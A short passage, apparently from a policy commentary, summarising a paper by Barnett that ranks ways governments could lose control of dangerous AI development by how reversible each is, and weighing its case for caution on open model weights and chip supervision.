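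The paper rates each way of losing control by how easily governments could reverse it. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them. Chips that have spread to hidden sites are difficult to recover. It is almost impossible to take back a more efficient training method, or a dangerous model whose weights are public. Since nobody can tell in advance which release will matter, Barnett recommends caution now.

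This argument is strongest for the publication of weights, which cannot be undone. Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days, but no government could have recalled GLM-5.3 even hours after its release. The argument is weaker for the whole plan, which would supervise chip owners and researchers for years because of a danger that may not appear. The plan also needs China's agreement, because the companies closest to publishing the next dangerous model are mostly Chinese.
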